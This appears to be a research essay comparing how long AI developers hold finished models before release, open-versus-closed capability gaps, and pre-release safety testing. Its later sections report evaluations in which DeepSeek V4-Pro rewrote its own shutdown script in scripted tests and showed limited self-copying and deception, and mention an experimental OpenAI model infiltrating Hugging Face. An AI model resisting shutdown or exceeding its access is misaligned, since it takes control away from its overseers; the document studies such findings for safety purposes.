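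Public previews make DeepSeek look faster than a closed developer that does similar work in private. Anthropic gave early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to its staff, whereas DeepSeek released an early V4 to everyone, 111 days before the official V4-Pro. If the two V4 releases count as one model, the public got it well before it was finished. If they count as separate models, each has its own hold, and outsiders can't calculate either from these dates. Counting them separately is better for open-weight models because published weights are fixed, but it means that DeepSeek can shorten the wait for a new model by publishing an earlier version.

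DeepSeek also released an experimental version of V3.2 on 29 September 2025, 63 days before the regular version on 1 December. DeepSeek's release list contains 16 language model releases between September 2024 and October 2026, or about one every 51 days. Most of them revise an existing model. The longest gap, 144 days, came just before the V4 preview, which suggests that DeepSeek's fast pace depends on frequent revisions and slows when it has to build a much larger model.

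The numbers in some of DeepSeek's model names are better read as release dates than as the dates training ended. R1-0528 came out on 28 May 2025 and V4-Pro-0813 on 13 August 2026. V3-0324 is listed under 25 March 2025, one day after the date in its name. If these numbers were read as the end of training, DeepSeek would seem to release its models within a day of finishing them.

### Kimi K3's two release dates

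DeepSeek opened hosted access to the V4 preview and published its weights on the same day. Moonshot launched hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. K3's hold ended when hosted access launched, but people who wanted to run the model on their own machines or modify it waited another 11 days.

Moonshot planned this second wait. Two days before the weights came out, its release page, *Kimi-K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), showed a countdown to 27 July. If the hosted and downloadable models had the same weights, K3 was finished by 16 July, and Moonshot kept the finished weights private for at least 11 days. Its limited capacity to serve users may have affected this schedule.

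Moonshot released the weights on 27 July along with a technical report, software that makes the model run faster, a library for communication between chips, and tools for running AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Moonshot may have spent some of the 11 days preparing this additional material. K3 is in the class of models with about three trillion parameters, so few people could have used the weights without the added material. Commey also cites K3 as an example of a model that takes more than a download to use.

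None of these dates shows how long Moonshot held K3 before the hosted launch. The launch, the countdown and the release of the weights could have looked the same whether K3 finished training in May or on 15 July. The 11 days are sometimes a useful measure of how long outsiders wait for open weights, but they aren't evidence that Moonshot releases models soon after training.

### Openness, country and distance from the frontier

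The next table sorts the models by openness and by the developer's country, since either could explain a short hold. "Not calculated" means that the comparison includes no estimate for the model. The developer may still have disclosed the dates.

| Weights | Country | Models | Holding periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | China | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Upper limits of 25 and about 38 days |
| Open | China | DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 | Good release dates, but no firm date for the end of training |
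| Open | China | Kimi K2 and K3.1, open Qwen models, GLM | Not calculated |
| Open | United States | Meta's Llama, Ai2's Olmo, Amazon's Ergo | Not calculated |
| Open | France | Mistral Large 4 | Not calculated |
| Closed | China | Alibaba's Max models | Not calculated |
| Closed | United States | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 3 | Fair estimates, from under 45 days to at most 218 |

All the open-weight models with usable limits are Chinese, and all the closed models with usable estimates are American, so openness and nationality fit these cases equally well. More precise figures for V3 or GPT-4 would not separate the two explanations, but holding periods for American open-weight models or closed Chinese ones could. If Llama and Ergo had short holds, openness would be the better explanation. If Alibaba released its hosted-only Max models as quickly as its open ones, nationality, or something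 else Chinese companies share, would look more important.

Meta would be a particularly good test because it published the weights of its Llama models, then turned to a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Comparing its holds before and after that change would keep the company and country the same. Behemoth, a large Llama model that Meta announced but did not release, would need separate treatment because its hold has no end date or, if Meta abandoned it during training, there was no finished model to hold. The research institute Ai2 publishes training logs for its Olmo models, which could provide more exact figures, although someone would still have to match the last log to the released weights.

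V3, held for at most 25 days, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held for at least 52, show the clearest contrast between the two groups with dated models. But both figures come from the same sentence by Amodei, who had a reason to date Sonnet early and V3 late. Grok 3, a closed American model, also weakens the contrast, because xAI held it for less than 45 days and may have held it as briefly as V3 was held.

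DeepSeek seems to have released V3 within weeks of finishing it, but V4 at least 58 days after chipmakers had a version. Being Chinese and releasing open weights can't explain the difference, because both were true of DeepSeek throughout. Its distance from the frontier, the best models available, may explain it. Amodei estimated that V3 was close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, while DeepSeek reported that V4 was about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier on reasoning tests. A company with a more competitive model might spend longer preparing it, because more people will use and examine it.

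That explanation is only a possibility. V4 also involved extra work on Chinese chips, which could account for the whole difference, and its 58 days may include training. xAI released Grok 3 quickly even though it was close to the frontier. Distance from the frontier fits DeepSeek's history better than openness or nationality does, but the dates are too few and too uneven to show that it predicts short holds in general.

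## Whether quick release leaves less hidden capability

A developer that releases its models soon after finishing them usually has less hidden capability, meaning a smaller difference in ability between its best finished model and the best one the public can use. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A developer's models get better at a steady rate.
2. While a developer holds a finished model, the public can't use the improvement.
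3. So the shorter the hold, the less capability is hidden.
4. Developers that release quickly release their best models.

The claim that longer holds hide more capability is fairly sound. The assumption that developers who release quickly are releasing their best models is weaker, because a developer can publish one model within days of finishing it and never publish a stronger one.

### How much a hold hides

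As with the loaves on the bakery's rack, a developer that finishes a model every P days and holds each one for H days has on average H/P models waiting. If ability grows by g points a day, each new model is g × P points better than the one before, so

average hidden capability = (H/P) × (g × P) = g × H

The amount of hidden capability depends on how long a developer holds its models and how fast they improve, not on how often it finishes them. If two companies improve at the same rate, one that finishes models twice as often has twice as many waiting for release, but each is only half as large a step.

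The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, can provide a value for g. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index, and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months later, scores about 158, a gain of roughly one point a month. The other inputs in this table are invented.

| | Long hold | Short hold |
|---|---|---|
| Days between finished models (P) | 60 | 60 |
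| Days each model waits (H) | 180 | 15 |
| Average number waiting (H/P) | 3 | 0.25 |
| Average hidden capability | About 6 points | About half a point |

An average of 0.25 means that one model is waiting to be released a quarter of the time, and none is waiting the rest of the time. Six points is a little less than the difference between GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out three days apart in April 2026.

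Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, a model held for 180 days can complete tasks about twice as long as the best public model can, and one held for 15 days can complete tasks about 6% longer.

The formula gives a long-run average and is a poor guide to any single hold, because real progress is less steady. Cloutier and colleagues note that closed models did not rise much above GPT-4 for more than a year, because OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. Holding GPT-4 Turbo for six months would have hidden little new ability, far less than holding o1-preview for the same time.

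The comparison also covers only finished models. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that both DeepSeek and American companies had many more chips than they needed for their headline models, and sometimes used the extra ones to train larger models that weren't ready yet. A developer that releases every model as soon as it is finished could still have a much stronger one in training.

### What a release gap measures

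Most comparisons of open-weight and closed models include only publicly available models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged these lags.

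The four-month average lag depends on how Epoch defines "significantly". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model that is probably still worse can count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

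Epoch gives two reasons why even its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed laboratories also don't always release their most capable models, and the index covers only models with enough public results. Those unreleased models are the hidden capability at issue here, so a gap measured between released models can't show that closed developers have little of it.

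In an earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at 3.5 months, though its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3. At times there was no gap. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The increase to four months may not be real, because four lies well inside the earlier interval and Epoch changed its method from averaging over levels of ability to averaging over days.

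The gap between Chinese and American models looks larger than the gap between open and closed ones. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch says this closely resembles the gap between open and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But the average gap for Chinese models is twice as long, partly because Llama narrows only the gap between open and closed models. Epoch also used a different rule in this comparison, counting models as equal if their scores were within one point of each other.

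*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, the highest of any open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

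When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an average over all days, like Epoch's, tends to be longer than a lag measured at launch. The 64 days also include a 12-day wait for the weights. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot opened hosted access on 23 October, 52 days after the release of Fable 5.1.

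### From release gap to training gap

Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Holding periods make it possible to correct for this. The training gap is the time between the dates on which two equally able models finished training:

training gap = release gap + closed hold − open hold

Measuring the gap between the two models' finish dates instead of their release dates adds the time the closed model was held and subtracts the time the open-weight model was held. All the dates must refer to the same kind of release. A hold ends when hosted access opens, so the release gap for K3.1 Pro should be 52 days, not 64.

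Suppose the release gap is Epoch's four months, and the closed developer held its model for three months and the open developer for half a month. The training gap is then 4 + 3 − 0.5 = 6.5 months. If both held their models for one month, the training gap is four months. If the closed developer held its model for one month and the open developer for two, it is three months. Releasing faster than their closed rivals therefore makes open developers look closer to the frontier than they were in the laboratory.

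Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet 189 days before DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. If Anthropic held Sonnet for seven to twelve weeks after training and DeepSeek held V3 for up to two, Sonnet finished training 224 to 273 days before V3, or about seven to nine months. Amodei put the gap at seven to ten months, but his figure doesn't independently confirm this estimate because the estimates of both holds rest largely on dates he gave.

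The result also depends on whether V3 had caught up with the original Sonnet. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI scored V3 at 132 and Sonnet at 130, but Amodei wrote that Sonnet remained notably ahead in many tests inside and outside Anthropic. If Amodei was right, V3 matched only an earlier, weaker model, and its lag was longer than nine months.

For K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1, the data support only an upper limit on the training gap. Anthropic held Fable 5.1 for at most 92 days, so the gap was at most 52 + 92 = 144 days, minus however long Moonshot held K3.1 Pro. It could be nearly five months, or less than two if both companies released promptly.

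### Whether open models are catching up faster

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models need to catch up with closed ones has halved with each era. They divide the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, and choose a separate set of benchmarks for each because old tests stop distinguishing between new models. Within an era, they set the best result on each benchmark to 100, score the other models relative to it and average the results. They then measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

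In the early scaling era, open models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

A trend based on three eras is fragile, and the last figure depends on the choice of closed model. Cloutier and colleagues started the last era with Opus 4.5 because AI experts regarded it as more reliable in use. GPT-5.2 scored higher on their chosen benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is a clear improvement but less than a halving.

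Other measures show less change. Nathan Lambert writes in the newsletter Interconnects that the gap is holding steady at about six months and that open models are not meaningfully accelerating towards the best closed ones. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's claim, because SemiAnalysis measures how long open models take to match one fixed model, while Lambert describes how far they are behind the best closed models at any given time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example from June 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

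Longer safety testing at closed laboratories could also make open models look better by shrinking the release gap, even when open developers are no faster. Cloutier and colleagues respond that the delay before Fable's release was much shorter than the delay before GPT-4's.

Their catch-up times don't involve either of those models. Testing the objection directly would require the holds for o1-preview and Opus 4.5. By the training-gap formula, the drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 could be an illusion only if the difference between closed and open holds had grown by 3.7 months in little more than a year. Nothing in the known dates suggests that it did, and holds at closed laboratories probably became shorter over the period.

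So the reply successfully defends the trend, but it doesn't show that the current gap is as small as it looks from release dates. Moonshot released K2.6 4.8 months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the model K2.6 had overtaken. If Anthropic held Opus 4.5 for two months before release and Moonshot held K2.6 for two weeks, K2.6 finished training more than six months after Opus 4.5.

The benchmarks may also overstate open models' capability. Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on the agentic-era composite, yet the SemiAnalysis staff prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, but also say developers can easily tune a model to public tests.

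### Whether quick releasers release their best models

DeepSeek is the clearest case of an open developer that finished models and didn't publish them. These were the specialist models that V4 was trained to imitate. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, more than ten of them served as teachers for a single student, which became the released model. The student generates its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each possible next word closer to those of the teacher for that subject.

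A teacher could be better than the student in its own field and worse at everything else. It would then add nothing to DeepSeek's overall hidden capability, but could matter a lot to someone worried about a particular field, such as hacking. The teacher's advantage may be small, since DeepSeek says that this way of combining models practically avoids the loss of performance common with other methods.

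Student models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger teacher model, lose more capability when they are much smaller than the teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with its students. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. DeepSeek released both R1 and its students, so it hid nothing. But a developer could publish only the student and still appear to have released its new model promptly.

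DeepSeek's training system can handle teacher models with trillions of parameters, while V4-Pro, the larger of the released models, has 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek could therefore have used a larger, unreleased model as a teacher, but this does not show that it did. Willison recalls rumours in 2024 that Anthropic had distilled Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a larger, unreleased model called 3.5 Opus. Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model had played a part in Sonnet's training.

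Alibaba's hosted-only Max models aren't hidden, since the public can use them, but anyone who judges Alibaba by its downloadable models will leave them out. So far this omission seems to have mattered little. Epoch AI scores Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, at 144.9, slightly below the 145.8 of an open-weight Qwen3 model released two months earlier. The preview of Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 in April 2026, while Kimi K2.6, released the same day with open weights, scored 151.6. These scores have wide uncertainty, especially Qwen3-Max's, which could plausibly be anywhere from 140 to 159. Epoch noted in its newsletter in April that Alibaba was showing signs of moving further towards closed releases, which would make the omission more serious.

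Some models are never released, such as Meta's Behemoth. An abandoned model adds to hidden capability only if it is better than what the developer already offers, and companies often drop models because they disappoint. Still, a developer that releases nine models within a week of finishing them but withholds a much stronger tenth will look quick while hiding a lot of capability.

### When hidden capability exceeds what the public can already use

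A hidden model is not necessarily more dangerous than the models already on sale. For a developer behind the frontier, an unreleased model may be weaker than a product that its rivals offer to anyone. If all developers improve at the same rate, a trailing developer's best finished model exceeds the best public model only when

its holding period > its release gap

If a developer's releases trail the public frontier by four months and it holds each model for half a month, its hidden model is still three and a half months behind that frontier. But when a closed developer at the frontier finishes training its next model, that model is likely to be better than anything the public can use, so even a short hold gives the company abilities that nobody outside can study or prepare for.

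Differences in computing power make it unlikely that a trailing developer is secretly far ahead. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI thinks learning from rivals' models can make up part of such a gap, but probably not all of it.

The argument is weaker for particular skills. DeepSeek reports that V4 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with very long texts, despite trailing it on reasoning and general knowledge. An unreleased specialist model from a developer behind the frontier overall could therefore be the best in the world at one skill. The argument also weakens as the release gap shrinks. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was only 52 days behind the closed model Fable 5.1 at its hosted launch, so Moonshot would need to hold a successor for only about two months to have something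 better than Fable 5.1, though closed developers would have newer models by then.

A public model can still be dangerous even though everyone can see it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It could do this even though open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity.

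## Whether quick release means less safety testing

A developer that releases a model three weeks after training has at most three weeks to test the finished version. But how long a developer holds a model is a poor guide to how much it tested the model, because developers also test unfinished versions and can spend a long hold on other work. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers clearly publish few safety results, but the evidence that they run fewer tests is weaker.

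Arguments about release speed and safety often confuse how long a developer had for testing with which tests it ran, which it published, or which could have stopped the release. Suppose an invented company, Ash, holds a finished model for 60 days, gives evaluators five of those days to test it, and publishes the results on a launch date it fixed before testing began. Another, Birch, holds its model for 10 days and publishes nothing, but its staff tested snapshots during three months of training and would have cancelled the release after a bad result. Ash looks more careful from outside, although Birch tested more and gave the results more influence over the release.

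### How long outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators' access to models is one of the few parts of testing with usable dates. The table draws on miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may contain errors. Among the evaluators, METR appears most often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks.

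| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Access or testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch; access time not stated |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited testers | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from the dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
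| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | First access 4 weeks before launch; 3 weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | First access 7 days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
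| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Most of these evaluators had between a few days and three weeks to test a model, even though closed laboratories have often held models for months. METR's work on o3 took at most three weeks of the 117 days between the model's preview and its release. GPT-4 is the clearest case of a long hold with a long period of outside testing. OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022, the month training reportedly ended.

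Opus 4.6 had the shortest window in the table. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and a second version two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. GPT-5 had the longest documented window of the recent models, at four weeks, which is about the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most such evaluations.

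Testing can also start before the hold and continue after it. Outside testers had snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, while OpenAI was still training it, until late June, more than a month after the launch on 13 May.

Even a thorough evaluation has little influence if it finishes just before launch. METR stopped testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, three days before OpenAI released it. METR had preliminary results for GPT-5 six days before its release. If either evaluation had produced an alarming result, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch to retrain the model and test it again.

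The table leaves out the developers' own tests and outside evaluations of undisclosed length. Anthropic gave AISI three working days with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's own staff had already worked with several snapshots. The table also includes no Chinese or open-weight models, so it can't show whether developers who release quickly give outsiders less time. It does give reason to doubt that developers who hold a model for a long time also give outsiders a long time to test it.

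### What Chinese developers publish

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, which China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, lists as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis counted a release only if it could match a published safety result to that specific model, and it also recorded whether the result was available by launch. The two middle rows of this table are calculated by subtraction from SemiAnalysis's figures.

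| What the developer had published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result for the model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result for the model, but only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could find | 813 | 94.9% |

These rules count only published test results. A company that tested every model but kept the results private would have all its releases in the bottom row. A general promise to test models would not count as a result either.

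Counting every release equally makes the record look somewhat worse than it is. The nine companies average 95 releases each, including minor models that few people would expect anyone to test for help with bioweapons. But this can't explain the whole result. If only one release in ten was important enough to need a published safety evaluation, and all nine results available at launch were for these models, the developers would still have published results on time for only about 10% of their important models.

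The count covers only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how much better American ones are. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish system cards for their main models, but a fair comparison would apply the same rules to all their releases, including minor ones.

When a developer publishes no safety results, it is hard to tell whether it ran the tests. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim reported that the system card for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, didn't mention any pre-release safety evaluations. He wrote that skipping them would be extremely irresponsible, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run them without publishing the results. He also thought that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

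How much a missing result reveals depends on how often the developer publishes the tests it does run. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a developer is as likely as not to have tested a model, and then finds no published result. If t is the share of its tests that the developer publishes, then

probability that it tested the model = (1 − t) ÷ (2 − t)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer ran a particular safety test. If it publishes 95% of its tests, a missing result lowers that chance to about 5%. If it publishes only 10%, the chance falls only to 47%. DeepSeek was much closer to the second case in 2025, so V3.2's system card is weak evidence that DeepSeek skipped the tests.

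DeepSeek has published safety results long after a release. In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's study of the risks of R1 and V3, which used standard benchmarks and the company's own tests, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). R1 had been public for about eight months by then, and V3 for nearly nine. The delay illustrates why publication at launch is an unreliable measure of testing, though DeepSeek may have run some of these tests after the models came out.

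These nine companies still probably tested less than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Publishing a good safety result takes little effort and reassures customers, so a company that had tested hundreds of models would have reason to publish more than a handful of results. This inference is based on incentives and is considerably less certain than the finding about publication.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices, shows a similar pattern. Transformer reports that Anthropic received the highest grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also in the C range. DeepSeek and Meta each got a D, but so did xAI, whose models are mostly closed. The index covers much more than testing, and it relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests in private would tend to get a low grade, just as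 it would do badly in the SemiAnalysis count.

### Why releasing weights raises the stakes

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model because the developer has fewer ways to correct a mistake. Hall notes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that companies with proprietary models can restrict how people use them and change the safeguards when new risks appear. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take back copies they have already downloaded.

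Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, had already been released when people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The original distributors eventually pulled the model, but it still circulates widely, according to Transformer.

A rough calculation with invented inputs illustrates how much this can change the value of extra testing. Suppose two more weeks of tests have a 5% chance of finding a serious fault that would otherwise be found only after release. If a closed developer would take 30 days to notice and repair the fault, the tests prevent an average of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 days of public exposure. If people would keep using faulty open weights for two years, the same tests prevent 0.05 × 730 = 36.5 days, or about 24 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on how long people keep using old weights, but the reasoning suggests that open developers should hold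 comparable models longer for testing than closed ones, whereas DeepSeek has a reputation for doing the opposite.

The main counterargument is that publishing weights lets many more people test the model. The security researcher Hanna Foerster told Hall that some closed providers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models can also help when closed ones refuse. After an experimental OpenAI model infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because American commercial models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

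Outsiders may therefore examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. Their findings help users and help the developer improve its next model, but come too late to change who has the current one. Quick release has an advantage if the main concern is faults that users can guard against once they know about them. But testing after release is a poor substitute for testing before it if the concern is an ability that would help someone build a weapon.

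### Two open releases with testing beforehand

OpenAI had planned to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in mid-July 2025, but on 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company needed time for more safety tests. His reason was that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI published them 25 days later, on 5 August.

OpenAI researchers described the most important tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Testing gpt-oss only with its safeguards in place would have missed what a determined user could do with the weights, so they retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on practice hacking challenges.

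The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below the "High" danger level in both fields under its risk framework. It was at most slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with o3 is limited because o3's safeguards stay on OpenAI's servers, where users can't remove them. An open-weight model could be weaker than o3 and still be more useful to a criminal. The better argument for release was that gpt-oss stayed below the danger level even after hostile retraining and added little to the capabilities of models people could already download. OpenAI judged its own model, but the test suited an open-weight release, and a bad result would have been a strong reason not to go ahead.

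The government evaluation of Kimi K3 came four days before Moonshot published the weights. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3's hacking ability and compared it with other models. The article's named author appears to be an AI writer, so the figures below are less reliable than the institutes' own report would be.

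| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws, out of the same 41, through which the model could run any code it chose | 0 | About 20 for most models with strong cyber skills |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

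K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. It beat the open-weight GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on the first test. The institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

The safeguard finding attracted the most attention in Park's account, but it mattered mainly for hosted access, because anyone who downloaded the weights could have removed even strong safeguards. For the release of the weights, the finding about capability was more important. K3 was the most capable open-weight model but was well behind the American ones.

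Moonshot opened hosted access to K3 before releasing the weights, so outsiders could test the model while the company could still hold the weights back. The institutes published their evaluation before the weights came out, but they had no apparent power to stop the release, and Moonshot gave no sign that their findings could have stopped it. The company released the weights on the date it had announced.

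### DeepSeek's outside evaluation

DeepSeek has recently commissioned more rigorous testing, but only after release. It released the official V4-Pro on 13 August 2026, and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published its evaluation of the model 104 days later, on 25 November. That was too late for a bad result to affect the release, though it could have influenced the next model. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had already reported problems with a DeepSeek model in October.

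DeepSeek paid for the Concordia study, which raises a concern about independence. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the consultancy designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself. DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two companies agreed beforehand on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Those are reasonable protections, though a consultancy may still hope for more work from the same client.

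The tests covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026) reports that V4-Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas. According to Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026), Concordia found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, and that it was considerably safer than the April version.

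In the most widely reported result, V4-Pro rewrote the script meant to switch it off in 40% of the relevant tests without DeepSeek's added guardrails, and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The guardrails run on DeepSeek's servers and are not part of the download, so 40% is the better figure for people who run the model themselves. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that the researchers saw the behaviour in scripted tests, not in live use, so the 40% figure does not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

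Faisal also describes the testing as black-box, meaning the evaluators worked from the model's inputs and outputs. Such tests can show how the published model behaves, but not how it could behave if someone retrained its weights. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss was more demanding on that question, although OpenAI did it in-house. According to Crónica Viva, the researchers warn that skilled attackers could get around the safety improvements in the August version.

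### DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing serious risks from its models. The policy gives safety tests a formal role in the decision to release. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek assesses the risks of hosted access and open weights separately, and must test every model it plans to publish without the guardrails that protect its hosted service. ChinaTechNews adds that each kind of release needs its own approval, so a model cleared for hosting does not automatically qualify for download.

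The tests check what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each of four fields: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) sets out the conditions for each tier.

| Tier | The model's level in the field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
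|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish after its ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra risk analysis, strict protections, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin |

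If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). On paper, these tests could stop a release. They could also lengthen DeepSeek's holds, but only if they delay hosted access and not just the release of the weights.

The tiers depend on what other developers have released, which makes them easy to apply but means a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose DeepSeek judged cyber risk by the V8 test above, and K3 was still the strongest open-weight model. A DeepSeek model that scored 50% would be in L2, because its score is between K3's 32% and the American average of 76.2%. If a rival then published a model that scored 55%, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. DeepSeek could therefore make a model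 easier to publish by waiting for rivals to release stronger ones.

One argument for such a rule is that once an equally capable model is available for download, publishing another adds less risk than publishing the first did. OpenAI used a similar comparison for gpt-oss. But if several developers reasoned this way, each could publish a model level with or slightly below the strongest one available, and the total risk could rise even though no single release added much. 程 reports that DeepSeek's analysis must record both marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, which addresses this problem if the committee takes the cumulative figure seriously.

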